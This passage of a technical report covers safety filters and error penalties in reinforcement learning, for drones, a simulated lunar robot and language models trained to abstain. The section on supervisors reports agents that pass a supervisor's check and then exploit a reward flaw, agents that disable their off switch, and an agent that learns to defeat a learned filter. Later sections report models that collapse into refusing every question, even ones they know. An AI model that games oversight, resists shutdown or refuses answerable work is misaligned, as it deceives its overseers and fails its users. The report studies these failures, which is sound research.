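Filtered agents also needed less training. The fastest filtered agent reached 80% of its final return seven times faster than the fastest unfiltered agent, and it passed a return of 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching 200 in simulation took nearly three times as long. Needing fewer steps matters more when every training step happens on a real robot.

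The final return was only slightly higher with the filter than with a well-chosen penalty, at 214.1 compared with 210.3. The result was similar in flights with a real drone, where the maximum score was 375. The best filtered agent scored 316.1, an agent trained with a penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and an agent trained with neither scored 263.5.

### Why an agent comes to depend on the filter

The last column of the table shows two filtered agents that could barely fly without the filter. Suppose the speed limit is 2 metres per second and the filter reduces any faster command to 2. Commands of 2, 5 and 50 then produce the same flight and the same reward, so training doesn't favour 2. Without the filter, the drone tries to carry out whatever command the agent happens to have learned.

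Penalising corrections separates the three commands, with no penalty for the command of 2, a penalty of 9α for 5 and one of 2,304α for 50. The penalty has to be large enough to stop the agents depending on the filter. With α at 0.1 or 1, they still depended on it. With α at 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but 3.4 points lower than at the best setting.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the same dependence in a simulated task where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They tested each agent on 1,000 random layouts.

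| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and charge | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Charge only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with neither the filter nor the penalty. Agents trained with the penalty did about equally well without the filter whether or not they had also trained with it, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the ability to manage without a filter. The filter prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both and ran the real robot with no filter. It steered around obstacles even when told to walk into them, and climbed steps 30 centimetres high, which a robot trained with neither could not do.

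An agent's dependence on a filter does no harm if the filter stays on. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce performance, although filters have a reputation for doing so. Their ideal filter steps in only when an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can always avoid failure. Any policy that is already safe passes through unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available. The filter makes every other policy safe too, so none of them can get more reward than the best safe one. An agent that learns to do as well as possible with the filter on therefore matches the best safe policy, with no safety term in its reward.

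The proof holds only if every attempt starts in a safe state, the filter and the environment stay the same over time, and the agent keeps the same filter after training. Filters for complicated robots usually only approximate the ideal. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned filter for competing robots and treats keeping the same filter after training as critical, because the robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through a learned filter without a safety term. It keeps a record of earlier unsafe and near-unsafe moments so that the filter does not forget them as the policy changes.

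### Cutting off reward when a robot breaks a limit

A designer can also leave the robot's commands unchanged and reduce the reward it receives after breaking a limit. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, used this approach on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. In lunar gravity, the robot had to walk to a target up to 2.5 metres away and bring the end of its arm to a given position and angle.

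They used a method called Constraints as Terminations, which treats each violation as a chance that the attempt's reward ends there. That chance is

δ = the largest value, over all limits, of p × (excess ÷ largest excess seen in training),

where p is the highest chance the designer allows for that limit and the fraction cannot exceed 1. Training multiplies the reward for the current step and all later steps by 1 − δ. The simulation itself continues.

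Suppose the robot may move at up to 0.25 metres per second, the largest excess so far is 0.4 and p is 0.25. Moving at 0.35 gives δ = 0.25 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.0625, so the robot loses 6.25% of its reward from then on. Ten such steps in a row, which take a fifth of a second, leave it with 52% of that reward.

As with exclusion, the designer does not have to work out a penalty in points, but the choice of p still determines how much extra reward makes a violation worthwhile for the agent. For hard limits, p is 1, so a violation at the largest excess removes all later reward. The study describes any hard violation as ending all later reward. For soft limits, p rose during training from 0.05 to 0.25. At 0.25, one violation at the largest excess leaves 75% of the remaining reward, so it benefits the agent only if it raises that reward by more than a third. Since only the worst violation counts at each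 step, breaking a second limit less severely adds no penalty.

### How a violation can shrink a penalty

Robot rewards usually include penalties for wasting power and moving jerkily, and these cause trouble when a violation multiplies the whole reward. Consider a step that earns 5 for progress and loses 8 in penalties, for a total of −3. If the robot also breaks a limit with δ = 0.5, the total becomes

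(1 − 0.5) × (5 − 8) = −1.5.

The violation improves the result by 1.5 points, and with δ = 1 the total would rise to 0. If each of the next nine steps also totals −3, a single violation with δ = 0.5 at the start reduces the overall loss from 30 to 15. The grid-world agent of Nangue Tasse and colleagues faced a similar choice, because walking into an unsafe state ended its penalty of 1 per step.

When a step's total is positive, a violation lowers it but also shrinks the penalties within it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this happens at the worst moments. Fast, forceful movements use more power and are also the ones that exceed the limits on speed and torque, the turning force at a joint.

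Their remedy is to make every part of the reward zero or more. In place of a penalty for using power, the robot receives a bonus for saving it:

bonus = weight × exp(−power used / μ),

where μ is half the motors' peak power. With a weight of 8, a step that uses no power earns a bonus of 8, while one at peak power earns about 1.1. Adding the 5 for progress gives 6.1 for the wasteful step, and a violation of 0.5 now cuts this to about 3. Multiplying a number that is never negative by 1 − δ can only reduce it or leave it at zero, so the violation no longer brings any relief.

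Every attempt lasted 10 seconds, so the robot could not collect more bonuses by prolonging one. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a version with ordinary penalties for comparison, so the case for the remedy depends on the algebra.

### What the lunar robot learned

On the easiest terrain, the arm ended up 3.2 centimetres and 6.8 degrees from its target on average. The position error grew to about 7 centimetres on the steepest hills and 13 centimetres in craters with slopes of 30 degrees. The hard limits forbade the robot from falling over, hitting the ground too hard with a foot, or touching anything with any part other than its feet. It broke none of these limits in a test of 5,000 attempts on easy rough ground.

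The table compares it with a robot trained on the hard limits alone.

| Soft limit | Time over the limit, all limits in training | Time over the limit, hard limits only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints far from their usual position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Foot stumbling | 0% | 3.42% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

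Without the soft limits, the robot still tracked its targets well, so the task reward alone did little to make it move gently. Removing only the limit on joint position raised violations of that limit to 52.91% and left violations of most other limits nearly unchanged.

The robot exceeded the limit on body speed for more of the time than any other limit because this limit conflicted with the task. At 0.25 metres per second, a robot covers 2.5 metres in 10 seconds, so it could reach the farthest targets in time only by moving at the limit the whole way. A soft limit lets the robot go faster to reach those targets, which a hard limit would have made it give up. The percentages measure how long the robot exceeded each limit but not by how much, and all of the tests were in simulation.

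### When a supervisor replaces the chosen action

Some safeguards replace an agent's action with a quite different one, as when a person takes over the wheel. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compared four training algorithms and showed that whether the agent learns to work around such a safeguard depends on the algorithm.

Three of the algorithms estimate the return of each action from its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next action, but they differ in which next action they use. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, even if the supervisor would block it. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would pick. Langlois and Everitt proved that both end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so it accounts for interventions at later steps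 but not at the current one. Evolution strategies, the fourth algorithm, try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they account for every intervention.

In the main test, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task as intended earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. When the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaced the agent's real action with an abort, which earned −3.

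| Algorithm | Choice | Behaviour in the simulation | Result of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Aborted, −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task honestly | Exploits the flaw in reality, 3 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 runs. Evolution strategies scored highest by passing the check and then exploiting the flaw where doing so gave more reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that scored −3 arguably preferable, because they exposed the flaw to the supervisor.

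Ignoring interventions is not always an advantage. In a second test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In a third, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. If training records the action the agent chose, before any replacement, Q-learning treats the replacement as part of how the world works and learns to allow for it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recorded the commands the agent chose for the drone, which let the agent adapt to the filter and come to depend on it. If training records the action that took place, Q-learning ignores the replacement. However,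 the proof for this case assumes that the agent keeps carrying out every action in every situation. If a supervisor always blocks an action, the agent can't learn what that action does.

### Knowing what to block

Blocking actions puts more work on people. Leike and colleagues note that someone has to understand which actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome, and in difficult fields they may need help from other AI systems. For a drone, the designer can set limits on position and speed. But in SafeLife, a designer would struggle to list the moves to forbid, because damage can appear long after the move that caused it.

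A program can learn what to block from human decisions, but it may make mistakes that an agent can exploit. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

Even when the limits are clear, a filter that plans ahead has to predict where each command will lead. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far the real drone's movements departed from their model and found errors of up to 0.127. Because the measurements contained many outliers, they designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052, so its safety guarantee did not cover the largest errors they had seen.

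## Penalising wrong answers in language models

A safety filter can block a drone's command because it can predict that the command will break a limit. A filter would need the right answers to block a language model's wrong ones. But training questions come with known answers, so designers can penalise mistakes during training. The model's safe alternative is to abstain by saying "I don't know".

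### Why guessing never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model that doesn't know a date scores higher on average by guessing a random day of the year than by saying "I don't know". The guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003 rather than 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this all-or-nothing grading. The standard reward for training models on questions with checkable answers has the same form. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive,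 because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a wrong answer now costs λ, while a right answer still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is more than 0 when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Answering earns more than abstaining when the probability of being right is above this threshold. It corresponds to the indifference point for crash penalties, with abstaining in place of staying parked and a wrong answer in place of a crash.

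| Penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A designer can rearrange the formula to find the penalty for a chosen threshold t, which is λ = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues give the same formula, but they list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, when it should be 0.75/0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would do better to answer.

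Each question also has its own break-even penalty, q/(1 − q), which is 1.5 at 60% confidence and 19 at 95%. As λ rises, the best policy abstains first on the questions where the model's confidence is lowest, and the designer doesn't have to know which questions those are.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions for each question, as some human exams state the penalty for wrong answers. Without a stated threshold, a model that suits a lenient grader will do badly under a strict one, unless it is always right.

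### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers is enough. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate science. The prompts allowed the models to abstain, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximise their expected score. A control prompt mentioned no penalty.

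On the 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any setting, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 6% wrong loses about 5 points per question, while abstaining every time would score 0. Abstention was also rare in school mathematics. In one problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3's reasoning identified "I don't know" as the safest reply, but its final answer was a wrong number.

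The graduate science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. The models were much less accurate on science than on school mathematics, which may have made their uncertainty easier to detect. All 11 models are at least a year old, so newer ones may respond differently.

### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then added the penalty to the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads a statement from each of five, six or seven inhabitants and must work out which are knights and which are knaves. About a third of the puzzles were hard, with nested conditions.

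They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 80,000 puzzles. Each copy had a different penalty λ for wrong answers (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20), and the other settings were nearly identical. A reply that ignored the required format or exceeded the length limit received a penalty of 1.5λ. They used a version of group-relative training that does not divide by the spread of the group's rewards, so a larger penalty produced a stronger update.

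With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 got less than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. In a later test with randomly sampled answers, the model with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of puzzles, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. The reduction in errors is therefore large, but its exact size depends on the test.

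The model with a penalty of 10 made errors on fewer than 1% of puzzles. It was overcautious about a quarter of the way through training, when it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By the end, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and more than 95% of the hard ones. The model with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

To see which penalty gave the best model, Mohamadi and colleagues scored every copy under every penalty. Each copy did best at or near the penalty it was trained with. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.837 points per puzzle when scored without one, but −2.36 with a penalty of 20 per error. The copy trained at 10 averaged 0.559 under the penalty of 20. A model that always abstains scores 0, so the copy trained at 20 had missed a much better policy because of its training, not the scoring rule.

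### Mathematics and medicine

The puzzles are artificial, so Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives averages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems.

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
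| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced errors by another 2.5 percentage points but right answers by 19. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the model trained at 10 still scores better than the model trained at 5, averaging about 0.35 points per problem compared with about 0.30. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the model trained at 10 scores worst of the five. Depending on the model, 10–21% of the answers that the grading program marked wrong were actually correct and differed from the reference only in notation.

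A model could also lower its error rate by abstaining at random. To rule this out, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the model trained without a penalty had done on the problems where the model with a penalty of 1 usually abstained. It got 34% of them right, compared with 88.5% overall, so the penalised model abstained mostly on problems it was likely to get wrong. On the problems where the model with a penalty of 10 usually abstained, the model trained without a penalty got 75% right. Many of those problems were therefore solvable, although 75% is still well below the penalised model's threshold of 91%.

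The medical results were less encouraging. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical entrance exam questions, and it got half of them right when trained without a penalty.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Questions answered | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% |

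The models with penalties all cleared their thresholds, but the strictest one in the table answered only one question in fourteen. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 99.6% of questions. That may be close to the best policy, because a penalty can stop a model from guessing but can't teach it the medical knowledge it lacks, and this model probably knew very few answers with 91% certainty.

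An abstention can still be useful if the question passes to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem to the strictest model first and passed it to the next strictest whenever a model abstained. The full chain of five models got 90.0% of problems right and used 1.58 models per problem on average, but errors rose back to 10.0% because the last model had trained without a penalty. Leaving out that model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, which was only slightly better than the model with a penalty of 1 did alone.

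### Changing the reward for abstaining

A designer can also fix the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, r. Answering then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which beats r when

q > (1 + r)/2.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values of r on two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. They used medical questions from the same collection, each with four options plus "I don't know".

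| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 50.8% | 0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 78% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 10.3% | 41% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model abstained. This is as expected, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which already reaches the threshold for answering. As the reward rose, Qwen's share of right answers fell gradually from 60.6% to 48%. Granite's share fell abruptly, from 46.4% at −0.25 to 15% at 0, and it gave no right answers at 0.3.

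The abrupt change probably reflects how little Granite knew, since a model with similar confidence on most questions will cross the threshold on most of them at once. But 71% of the answers Granite still gave at a reward of 0 were right, which is above the 65% threshold in the last row, so abstaining on everything may have been slightly too cautious. The test set, with only about 100 questions, was too small to be sure.

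The same method failed on open-ended maths problems because training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, even when the prompt offered that option. After training with a reward of −0.25, it got more problems right but never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried giving the model example answers first, with "I don't know" as the correct reply to a random 30% of questions. After further training with a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the maths problems. Compared with before any training, its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

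### One model for many thresholds

These methods need a separate model for every penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one maths model for all penalties by choosing a penalty at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between stated penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 for separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

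An alternative is to train a model to report its confidence with each answer and then discard every answer whose confidence is below the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this with their own method on the maths problems. The two performed about equally when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty of 10, both had error rates just under 3%, but the model that reported its confidence got 42.7% of problems right, while the model trained with their method got 62.9%.

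In October 2026, He, He and colleagues successfully trained one model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They first explained why an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues had failed. That attempt used ordinary group-relative training, which divides by the spread of rewards within a group and can thereby cancel the size of a penalty. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, rewards of 0 and −1 for a threshold of 50% produce the same update as rewards of 0 and −9 for a threshold of 90%. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference between thresholds, and such groups were rare.

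He and colleagues left out the division, but the strict thresholds then dominated the updates, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a threshold of 90% and only 0.11 at 10%. They therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where t is the threshold. With b = 1, a right answer at a threshold of 90% gets a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one gets a penalty of 0.9. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. They raised b from 0 to 1 during training, because fixing it at 0 made the abstention rate fluctuate sharply and fixing it at 1 stopped the model from learning to tell the thresholds apart.

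Mohamadi and colleagues had already left out the division, so it cannot explain the weak result they got from their own single model. They did not rescale the rewards, and their training also differed in data, prompts and length, so the cause of that result is still unknown.

The new method worked on models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Across eight benchmarks, as the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt told it to answer everything, the smaller model got 57.4% right, slightly below the 58.2% for ordinary training. On competition maths, He and colleagues tested thresholds one percentage point apart, and accuracy generally met or exceeded the threshold, even for thresholds slightly above 90%, the highest used in training.

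But 81% is short of 90%, and the gap was much wider on factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger model's accuracy was on average 37 percentage points below the stated threshold, about the same as with ordinary training. It abstained more often than the ordinary model and so lost fewer points, but it would have scored higher by never answering. The training questions were maths problems and questions with supporting paragraphs, which may have taught the model little about the limits of its memory. He and colleagues trained each version only once.

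### How often leading models guess

The larger model also fell short on AA-Omniscience, by 21 points on average. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses this test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to compare leading models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the firm launched it, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

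The test includes what the firm calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of all those it does not answer correctly. The November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month in 2026 | Guesses when it does not know |
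|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

The same calculation for Mohamadi and colleagues' maths models gives 99% without a penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1 and 7% with a penalty of 10. This comparison cannot show which developers penalise wrong answers, or how heavily, because the questions are different and the firm measures how models behave rather than how they were trained.

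A model can also get a low rate by abstaining on questions it could have answered. In an earlier version of the rankings from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a model with only about a billion parameters. The rate therefore means little without the number of right answers. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but in November only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

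The test's overall score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives 0 for abstaining. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score in October, so a model can guess rarely and still know enough to lead. A heavier penalty would give the guess rate more influence on the ranking. Suppose one model gets 60% of questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another gets 50% right and guesses on 4% of the rest. Per hundred questions, the second model wins by 48 points to 36 under a penalty of 1, and by 32 to −152 under a penalty of 9.

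## When an error penalty teaches a model to refuse everything

A heavy penalty can also stop a model from answering questions it knows, as happened to the puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, proving that training can push a model far past the confidence threshold when three conditions hold at once.

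### The conditions for collapse

An error penalty teaches a model to refuse everything only if answering every question would lose points on average, as it does when the model's average accuracy is below the confidence threshold. This can happen on hard factual questions even when the penalty is light.

Abstaining must also be a separate action. In the analysis, the model calculates a number v for each question and answers with probability

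P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The model has a 50% chance of answering when v is 0 and a 1% chance when v is −4.6. It gets a reward of 0 for abstaining, whether or not it knew the answer.

Finally, the questions must share what Che and colleagues call a bounded readout. For every question, v = c₀ + c₁φ, where φ is an internal signal between 0 and 1 that carries some information about whether the model is likely to be right. Lowering c₀ makes the model less likely to answer every question, easy or hard, and the signal can offset at most |c₁| of that decrease.

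In the models analysed, removing any one condition prevents the collapse. For example, if every question had its own independent v, training would settle close to the intended threshold.

### How the push and the pull fade together

With a penalty of 4.5, answering beats abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are hard and the model has a 30% chance of getting each of them right, while it always gets the easy ones right. Answering a hard question then earns 0.3 − 4.5 × 0.7 = −2.85 on average, and answering an easy one earns 1. Answering everything earns an average of 0.8 × (−2.85) + 0.2 × 1 = −2.08 per question, abstaining on everything earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns 0.2.

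Early in training, the model may barely distinguish the two kinds. If it answers every question with the same probability P, its average score is −2.08P, so training raises the score by lowering P. Training does this by changing v, and a small change in v changes P by P(1 − P) times as much. The push on v is therefore

−2.08 × P(1 − P).

Designers often add a term that holds the model near its starting point. This term, the KL penalty, charges the model for the difference between its current probabilities and its original ones. For a choice between answering and abstaining, the difference is

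KL = P log(P/P₀) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − P₀)],

where P₀ is the original probability of answering. The derivative of this expression with respect to P is v − v₀, the distance that v has moved. Since training changes v and not P directly, the derivative again picks up the factor P(1 − P). With a weight of β on the KL penalty, the pull back towards the start is

β(v₀ − v) × P(1 − P).

The table shows both forces for a model that starts with a 90% chance of answering, with β set to 0.01.

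| Chance of answering | Average score | Push towards abstaining | Pull towards the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.87 | 0.187 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.04 | 0.520 | 0.0055 |
| 10% | −0.21 | 0.187 | 0.0040 |
| 1% | −0.021 | 0.021 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

As the chance of answering falls from 10% to 0.1%, P(1 − P) shrinks by a factor of 90, while the distance from the start only about doubles. The pull therefore weakens almost as fast as the push and stays below 5% of its strength throughout the table. Che and colleagues calculate that, in their own example with the same β, the pull and the push would balance only when the model answers about once in ten trillion attempts.

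A bonus for varied behaviour, another common safeguard, fades in the same way. Reversing the KL penalty would help. The penalty would then average over the original model's choices instead of the current model's, and it would grow without limit as P approaches zero. This would keep the answer rate from falling below a level roughly proportional to β.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

When P is small, v falls at a rate of about 2.08P, so P falls at a rate of about 2.08P². After training for time t, P is roughly 1/(2.08t) and the average score is roughly −1/t, which is about −0.1 at time 10 and −0.01 at time 100. On a graph of average reward, the model seems to improve steadily, but the score rises because the model answers fewer questions.

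The best policy in the example earns 0.2, so a reward curve that levels off at zero is a warning sign. A designer can check whether the model is refusing everything by also plotting the share of questions it answers.

The model can eventually recover as it learns to use φ to separate easy questions from hard ones. But that learning also depends on attempts to answer, which have become rare, and c₁ grows only with the logarithm of training time. In one simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the average score rose above zero at about time 11,500, but abstaining remained the model's most probable response to every question until after time 30,000.

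### How dividing by the spread erases the penalty

Standard group-relative training changes the threshold as well. Suppose only one of G attempts at a question answers, and it earns r. The other attempts abstain and earn 0, so the group's average is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is

(r − r/G) / [|r|√(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1) if r is positive, or −√(G − 1) if r is negative.

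The advantage no longer depends on the size of the penalty r, so every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. In a group of eight, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong answer has −2.65, whether r is 1, 4.5 or 100. If the answer has probability q of being right, its average advantage is proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above 0.5.

With λ = 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82 but the learned one is 0.5. On a question the model would get right 70% of the time, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. But the average advantage of answering is 2.65 × 0.4 = +1.06, so training makes the model answer more often.

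If answers become more common, groups start to contain several, so the size of the penalty matters again and training pushes the model back towards abstaining. For questions the model has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, the answer rate settles at around 1/G, where G is the group size. The group size, which designers usually choose for other reasons, therefore determines how often the model answers these questions.

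To check this on real data, Che and colleagues left a 1.5-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained only a small component that decided whether to answer. At low answer rates, training pushed this component equally hard with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Discarding groups of attempts in which the model never answers, as *DAPO* does, would not prevent the collapse into refusing everything, because the reward's expected effect per attempt stays the same.

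### Models that stopped answering questions they knew

Che and colleagues then trained whole models on short trivia questions with an error penalty of 4.5. The model got four-fifths of the questions right 15–35% of the time, and the rest at least 90% of the time. It had to start each response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse". The researchers did not divide by the spread, so the penalty kept its full size.

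They tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates. After 8,000 updates it was at most 0.002%. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge.

In a comparison run for each of the three, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept the KL penalty. The median chance of answering easy questions stayed at 100%, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. By the end of training, the push from the reward had fallen to zero in the collapsed models, and the pull from the KL penalty was almost zero.

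The 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it knew. It also collapsed within ten updates, and its median chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 updates. Its median then recovered to 100%, but the average reached only 65%, so the model still left many easy questions unanswered. This was a single run, but it fits the predicted late recovery.

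### Changing the reward as the model learns

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, had reported a similar collapse in April with a penalty of only 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions from Natural Questions, using groups of eight answers and dividing by the spread of rewards in each group. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Learning then stopped because all the answers in a group received the same reward.

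They traced the problem to groups that contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. If seven attempts are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65. Early in training, such groups outnumbered the other groups that affected abstention, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to answer more questions correctly.

Their method, KARL, sets rewards according to whether any attempt in a group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. For the first half of training, half of the questions instead use the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that reward, every attempt in a group with no right answer earns 0, so the group provides no training signal. This weakens the early push towards abstaining.

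The table compares results on Natural Questions. The last column gives the points earned per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 1.

| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama, fixed penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
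| Qwen, no further training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, right answers only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, fixed penalty of 1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
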